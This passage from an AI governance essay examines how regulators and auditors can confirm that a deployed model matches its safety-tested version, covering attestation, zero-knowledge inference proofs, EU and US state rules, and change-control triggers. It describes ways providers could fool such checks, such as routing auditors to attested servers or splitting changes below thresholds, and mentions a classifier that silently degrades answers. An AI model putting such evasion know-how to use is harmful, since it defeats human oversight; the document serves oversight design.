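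Their workaround is to have a TEE quantize the full model and sign a statement that the quantized copy came from it. They suggest that a developer could then audit the copy and deploy the full model. That audit would not be enough, because the statement doesn't prove that the copy behaves like the full model. In their own results, the quantized model was 7.5 points less accurate than the 16-bit one.

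### How attestation can mislead

A successful check shows only that two configurations match. If a safety committee approved a dangerous version of Heron 2, every server would attest to it correctly. Attestation can also fail to prove even that the configurations match.

The measurement could omit a component. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that the system card for Anthropic's Fable, published on 9 June 2026, disclosed a classifier that would silently degrade the model's answers if it detected someone using Fable to develop frontier language models. A measurement of the weights alone would miss this classifier, so a verifier has to know what the measurement includes, and the published list should specify this.

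The attested machine also may not be the one answering. A provider with ten attested servers and 990 ordinary ones could direct auditors to the ten. Schnabl and colleagues prevent this by having the TEE generate an encryption key and include its public half in the attestation. The user encrypts each prompt with that key, so only the attested TEE can read it. This protects only customers whose software won't send a prompt without a valid attestation. A task can also pass to other machines. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the check ran only when a request first entered the network, so agents that received the work later went unchecked.

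Finally, Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge that attestation offers no protection if the provider runs all of the attestation infrastructure. A company that designed its own chips and held their signing keys, for example, could sign any measurement it liked. They assume that the provider sets up the TEE honestly and can't tamper with it unnoticed afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype requires trust in Amazon. They propose repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that users can choose which manufacturer to trust, but then a flaw in any one of the TEEs could leak the model or the test questions.

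Physical access is a related problem. Nvidia's own documentation for the H100's protected mode puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes. Companies usually rent TEEs to protect their data from a cloud provider's software and staff, but here the party under suspicion owns the building and has unlimited time alone with the machines.

Attestation should be very good at catching an engineer who deploys the wrong file or edits a prompt without approval. Most of the documented cases involve mistakes or poor communication. Attestation is weaker against a large company willing to open up its own chips, and weaker still against a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

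### Proofs that don't depend on the chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not require trusting a chip's manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that the committed weights produce a particular answer from a particular prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

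Checking such a proof takes much less work than running the model. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a random test can check a multiplication with less work than redoing it. Suppose the provider claims that *C* = *AB*. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the provider claims a product *C* whose last number is 21. With *r* = (3, 5), the verifier gets (62, 130) for *A*(*Br*) and (62, 135) for *Cr*, and the difference exposes the error. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications and this check about 50 million. If all the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*, keeping only remainders after division by *p*,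 a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

This simple version requires the verifier to have the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the more elaborate sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about billions of numbers to claims about a few values at random points. The provider then shows that these values agree with its commitment. The arithmetic is done modulo a prime, *p*, of about 2.1 billion, so 5 and *p* + 5 count as the same number. A cheating provider could exploit this to change the calculation, so the system must also prove that the values stay within limits that prevent it.

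Several groups have now generated cryptographic proofs for answers from models large enough to be useful. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and researchers at institutions including EPFL and MIT released on 2 November 2026. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its speed and proof size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for zkLLM, an older system.

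| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2 7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick 400B | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 s |

The comparison is rough because the hardware and tasks differ. FlashProve's nine seconds is also an average. According to Solberg, the system processes requests in batches of 24, so a customer might wait nearly four minutes for a proof. Still, progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of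 weights.

Cryptographic proofs still take far too much computation to attach to every answer. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

A provider could instead prove only a random sample of its answers. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, an auditor who picked 300 at random after they were sent would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the provider could not prove. If proving an answer takes 80 times as much computing as generating it, proving one answer in 10,000 would raise the provider's GPU costs by less than 1%.

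*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that takes less computation because it reveals the model's calculations along one path through the network instead of proving all of them. Committing to the full record of a calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking a proof takes about 12. However, the proof reveals the weights on that path, and checking one path can miss an error elsewhere.

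### The provable version is another version

Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the software and how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs a calculation that always gives exactly the same result, so Solberg and the FlashProve team both converted their models to whole-number arithmetic.

Converting a model to whole numbers changes its answers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differed from its 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If two versions disagree at 7% of positions, independently at each one, they will agree on every token of a 100-token answer less than once in 1,000 times.

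Unsurprisingly, none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's whole-number version at every token, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An optional rule accepts some deviations, so more of the honest answers pass, but it gives a weaker guarantee. A provider that wants the strict guarantee has to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

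The whole-number version of a model needs its own safety tests, for the same reason that a quantized copy does. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but neither test measures whether the models still refuse dangerous requests.

An evaluator could combine the safety test with the proof by sending its questions to the whole-number version and asking for a proof with every answer. It would not need the weights. Its report would apply to whichever model is behind the published commitment, and customers could later check their own answers against the same commitment. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,140 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about three hours on one GPU.

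But FlashProve limits the prompt and answer to 1,024 tokens combined, which is far too short for a test in which a model spends hours trying to break into a network. Each commitment can also be used for only about 16 million requests. After that, the provider has to make a new one, and customers would need evidence that it covers the same weights.

FlashProve and Sable also differ in what they prove. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of an answer, though Ticong says it can check them all with no measurable loss of speed. Solberg writes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, the way models normally choose their words, and would accept an answer that the provider had cut short. Sable covers both points, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends it for open models. Solberg, whose system competes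 with FlashProve, openly acknowledges FlashProve's advantages, including much smaller proofs.

Neither system covers the classifiers and routing around a commercial model. The more ambitious *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from ordinary commercial services, including their hidden prompts and random sampling, without changing how they run. Its main result so far is a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds of GPU time. Part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is unfinished.

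The software could also contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol has the properties they claim. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

### Services and prototypes in late 2026

Commercial services now use attestation, mainly to protect data. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service, Azure AI Confidential Inferencing, that runs a language model inside a TEE and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt. That is close to what a board or regulator would need, provided somebody links the approved versions to safety results. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, is another example. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to it because outsiders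 can rebuild and inspect the software.

Anthropic has published research on what it calls confidential inference, which it says would protect model weights from theft and prove that user data stays private. In the 2025 design, a server gets the decryption keys only if its measurement matches the expected value. This check could also stop the server from running an unapproved version of the model. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research", as quoted by noze.

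Zero-knowledge proofs have not reached customers in the same way. Anthropic has built FlashProve, a prototype it had publicly committed to building, but neither Anthropic nor other laboratories currently plan to use it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which cites TechCrunch. Developers have their own reason to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that verifiable inference would help a company detect insiders who tamper with its models.

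In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed verifying a model's authenticity by checking that the code and weights in a trusted execution environment (TEE) are the same during evaluation as during deployment or training. They expected minimal versions of the techniques to be available soon. They were right about evaluation and deployment, since Schnabl and colleagues had a working prototype within a year, although it ran only a small model.

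Proofs of training have progressed more slowly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, committing to the weights takes about half an hour, and the proof takes another 131 seconds. But that proof covers a challenge of 512 tokens, while developers train large models on trillions.

A board would need a proof of training to confirm the developer's account of how the tested weights were produced, for example that a new checkpoint differs from the approved one only by ten days of training on harmless data. It doesn't need one to check whether customers are getting the tested model, because it can start from the weights the testers used.

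## When a changed model must be reviewed again

Hashes, attestation and proofs can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change requires another safety review. Most current rules leave much of that decision to the developer. They rely on words such as "material" and "substantial", which, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, are rarely defined clearly.

### The European Union

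The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and manage their risks. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later.

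The guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes such work as "never a new model". GPT-4o would therefore presumably have remained the same model through OpenAI's five major updates. The developer's duties continue throughout the lifecycle and don't restart with each update.

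Only another company can create a new model by modifying an existing one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that modified it would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become the provider of a new model. According to Orrick, even then that company's obligations cover only the modification.

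The more useful trigger for the original developer is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that Meta declined to sign. A signatory has to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools and more computation per answer, so changes outside the weights can count. Loosening a classifier probably would count if the report relied on that classifier. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU.

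The Code also has a documentation form on which providers give evidence of a model's authenticity, where available. The form's examples are a secure hash, if the provider distributes the model's files, and the web address, if it runs the model as a service. A regulator could use the hash to check the files. The address is much weaker evidence, because a provider can replace everything behind it and keep the same address.

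### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

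The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to describe in its published safety framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A company could set the threshold at a five-point gain on a hacking test, or promise only to use its judgement. Because it then has to comply with what it wrote, a cautious company has a reason to write something vague.

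It is unclear whether a new system prompt or classifier could count as modifying the model. The law's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe a model as something a developer trains. They count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that took 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train would become a frontier model after another 5 × 10²⁴ operations of such training. They don't mention prompts or classifiers. A developer could argue that changing a classifier leaves the model unmodified, and a regulator could reply that the framework also has to cover safeguards and that a classifier is a safeguard.

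The Californian law requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, not when it changes a model. Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the law when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

The transparency report also doesn't have to identify the version tested. It must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a developer could supply all of these without naming a snapshot. The closest thing to a requirement that the tested and released versions match is the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly presented a weaker checkpoint's results as the released model's might well violate the ban. A developer that honestly confused two checkpoints probably wouldn't, because the ban exempts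 reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York copied most of this. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the transparency report mirrors California's and had no counterpart in New York's original RAISE Act. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a companion to the bill that became law, has the same trigger and also leaves the developer to define it. The bill creates an office that can add reporting requirements, so New York could require snapshot identifiers or hashes without passing another law.

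A large developer in New York must also file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so retraining the model does not require a new filing.

Illinois became the third state to use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare a claim with a live service more easily if the summary named the snapshot, but Illinois doesn't require that either.

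| Rules | What triggers a new report | Do prompts and classifiers count? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The case for accepting the risks is "materially undermined" | They can | In use by signatories |
| California SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Unclear; the developer sets the test | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
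| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Starts on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |

None of these rules requires a developer to prove that the version it serves is the version it tested. Only one of the three state laws is in force in December 2026, and it lets the developer decide which of its own changes matter.

### Outside audits and the White House accord

Before SB 315 became law, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but someone must first discover the violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original limits were ten times higher.

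The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require an annual audit from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted ones, though the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

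The Act requires the auditor to assess whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties and to examine its internal controls, but not to compare versions. However, the developer must follow its own framework, so if it commits there to running every test on the final snapshot, the auditor should check that it did so. An Illinois audit could therefore be quite a good check, but only if the developer makes precise commitments.

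An annual audit also has to check which configurations ran earlier in the year, because hashing today's configuration doesn't show what was running last spring. The auditor can pick dates at random and check the deployment log for each. If an unapproved configuration ran for 30 days of the year, ten dates would have a 58% chance of including at least one of those days, and 25 dates would have an 89% chance. This works only if the log is complete and nobody has rewritten it.

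On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

It would be sensible for the companies to have a board committee approve configurations and an auditor check what is running, and they could arrange this well before the Illinois audits begin. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so its value depends on what each company asks its auditor to do. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over the scope of its assessment shows how much those terms can matter. A committee that wanted to use the accord for version control could instruct the auditor to compare live configurations with their approval records on dates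 the company doesn't choose.

### The companies' own triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, applies to new frontier models and to smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also applies to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI decides whether a major change to the classifiers meets that condition. It could, because OpenAI's Safeguards Report describes the protections around the model.

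Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for reassessing its models. Version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) since the last model assessed or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second condition was useful because it could catch a long series of small updates, none of which seemed important. Version 3 shifted the emphasis to the Risk Report on all deployed models.

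Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model to the public. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

These policies focus mainly on whether a model has become more capable. That is reasonable for companies worried about catastrophes, but it misses changes that leave capability largely the same. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model more sycophantic without making it much more capable, and loosening a classifier makes it easier to get dangerous answers from a model that could already produce them. Judging by Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, the policies also haven't led any developer to publish proof that its tested and served versions match.

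### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each tied to its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of requests, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the model's documentation |
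| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

To measure drift, a tester could turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the embeddings from before and after the change. The tester could also count how often the model still follows a required format. The component trigger relies on the developer's records instead of measurement, and it covers the changes that laws that focus on the trained model are most likely to miss.

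Heron 2, the imaginary model from the specimen approval record, shows how the three work together. In May, its developer loosens the chemistry classifier because students complain that it blocks their homework. The weights and system prompt stay the same. Suppose a regulator has adopted the proposal with these invented values: a two-point change in refusals, an embedding distance of 0.015 and a reporting period of seven days.

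| Trigger | Result for Heron 2 | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refuses 94.5% of 1,200 dangerous requests, down from 97% | Yes |
| Drift | Distance of 0.011; the unchanged service compared with itself gives up to 0.010 | No |
| Component | The classifier's hash has changed | Yes |

The drift test detects almost nothing because most of its prompts are unrelated to chemistry. The refusal test shows that Heron 2 now answers 30 dangerous requests it previously refused. The developer therefore has to log the change within a week and evaluate Heron 2 again.

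The measured change in the refusal rate is also imprecise. If the classifier newly allowed those 30 requests and newly blocked none, the 95% confidence interval for the true change runs from about 1.6 to 3.4 points. The refusal rate has almost certainly fallen, but possibly by less than the rule's two-point threshold. A regulator would have to specify whether the measured change or the interval triggers a review. Using the top of the interval would be safer and would give developers a reason to run larger tests.

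A full evaluation seems excessive here. The hacking test in Heron's approval record used a helpful-only variant without classifiers, so the new classifier can't have affected its result. The expert red teaming used the old classifier, so the experts should at least repeat their chemistry attacks. A better rule would require the developer to repeat every test whose result the change could plausibly have altered and explain why it skipped the others.

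The timing of the new evaluation matters more. Abraham and Bucknall propose a reporting period for component changes but don't specify whether a new evaluation must come before release. If Heron's developer ran the refusal test only after loosening the classifier for everyone, users could get the additional dangerous answers until the test finished. The test is automated and needs only 1,200 requests, so the developer would have little excuse for not running it before release.

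### Objections to the triggers

Any number a regulator picks will be somewhat arbitrary. No fact about chemistry makes a two-point fall in refusals acceptable and a three-point fall unacceptable. Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative, and they treat the choice of which behaviours matter as a normative one that they don't try to settle. But people can at least criticise and correct a published number. If a law refers only to a "substantially modified" model, each developer chooses its own threshold, and outsiders may never learn what it is.

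A bigger problem with thresholds is that a developer can stay under them by making changes in small steps. Four updates that each lower the refusal rate by 1.5 points would each stay under a two-point threshold, but together they would lower the rate by six points. Each update should therefore be compared with the last reviewed version, not with the version it replaces. The developer would have to keep that reviewed version in working order, or at least keep its results on the same test.

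Developers may also tune their models to the test, as they can with any prompts they know in advance. Abraham and Bucknall suggest keeping the questions private and changing them regularly, much as Ristea and Mavroudis do, but concede that neither remedy would eliminate the problem. Changing the questions also makes results harder to compare. If May's questions are harder than January's, the refusal rate will fall even if the model hasn't changed, so the tester has to put the new questions to the old version as well. The component trigger is much harder to evade by tuning, because loosening a classifier changes its hash however the model answers. A developer could still leave the change out of the log, which is a reason to have auditors.

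Reviews could also delay urgent safety fixes, an objection Abraham and Bucknall don't discuss. Suppose people are using a newly discovered trick to get 50 dangerous answers a day from a model. Engineers have a fix, but a full review takes ten days. Waiting would allow 500 dangerous answers. If the fix has a 5% chance of causing a different fault that produces 200 such answers before someone notices, releasing it immediately would cause ten on average. In this example, the developer should release the fix and review it afterwards.

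The same argument doesn't apply when a developer wants to loosen a safeguard, because waiting does not expose anyone to extra danger. This suggests that tighter safeguards should go live at once and looser ones should wait for the test. But a stricter filter on conversations about suicide could block a harmful answer to one user and a helpful one to another, so even an emergency fix needs a prompt review.

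Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because these would raise compliance costs, expose providers to more audits and take away some of the freedom that silent updates now give them. Logging changes should be cheap for a company that already tracks its own software. Publishing the log is a bigger step, since only two of the nine developers in the study flag safety-relevant changes in their public release notes. Giving the log to a regulator in confidence and publishing only a short notice would avoid helping attackers.

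The proposal also fits hosted models better than open ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify and serve the model, and the developer may never know. Abraham and Bucknall leave that case to future work.

### Changes approved in advance

Abraham and Bucknall answer the complaint that such rules can't work in a fast-moving industry by pointing to aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices, which all have formal rules for changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the closest precedent, because it regulates medical devices that contain AI and has had to deal with makers who want to keep retraining their software.

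Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs new clearance from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the agency has had explicit authority to approve some changes before they happen, through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance on such plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

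1. a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. a protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests, the scores a new version has to reach and the way users will receive it;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Afterwards, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes its tests. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners if it still finds at least 92% of strokes in a protected set of test images. A retrained version that found only 90% could not be released under the plan. The plan would not cover a version for children, so the manufacturer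 would have to submit a new application for it.

An AI developer's safety committee could approve a similar plan together with a model. For Heron 2, it might look like this:

| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier on newly discovered attacks | Release at once if the system refuses at least 97% of a private set of dangerous requests and blocks no more than 2% of harmless chemistry questions; log within a day |
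| Return to an earlier approved configuration | Release at once; log within a day |
| Loosen a classifier | Test first, then ask the committee |
| Add a tool or change the weights | Repeat all affected tests, then ask the committee |

This would answer much of the worry about slow fixes. Engineers who found a dangerous fault on a Sunday night would already know what they could do about it, because the committee would have set the conditions calmly, months before. The May change to Heron 2 would have gone to the committee, which would have seen the fall from 97% to 94.5%. The limit on blocking harmless questions is needed because a classifier that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the refusal test.

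The comparison with medical devices fails in several ways. A device has a stated purpose, so its manufacturer can collect relevant scans and measure how often the program is correct. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and no set of test questions comes close to covering those uses. A plan can therefore work well for a narrow component, such as a classifier for chemical weapons, but would be much less convincing for a new set of weights, which could affect any of the model's uses.

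Unlike a device that detects strokes, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests also faces attackers who try to avoid detection. One that stopped 97% of these requests in January may stop far fewer in June because people have shared a new trick, even though nobody has changed the system. The FDA's plans are mainly about changes to the device, so a plan for an AI model would also need an expiry date, or a rule that a serious new attack reopens the approval.

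The most important difference is that a device manufacturer has to persuade a regulator, the FDA, that its plan is safe, and the FDA can keep the device off the market. None of the three American state laws requires anyone outside the company to approve a frontier model, so the developer's own committee would approve the plan. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are a closer equivalent, because changes that the provider planned and had assessed from the start don't count as substantial modifications. But the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover AI systems used for particular high-risk purposes, not general-purpose models as such.

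The FDA can also inspect a manufacturer and examine its records of each change. An AI developer's plan would need a similar check. Without one, an engineer could loosen a classifier, log the change as routine retraining, and appear to comply with the plan. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could look for such mislabeled changes if the developer had included the plan in its published framework.
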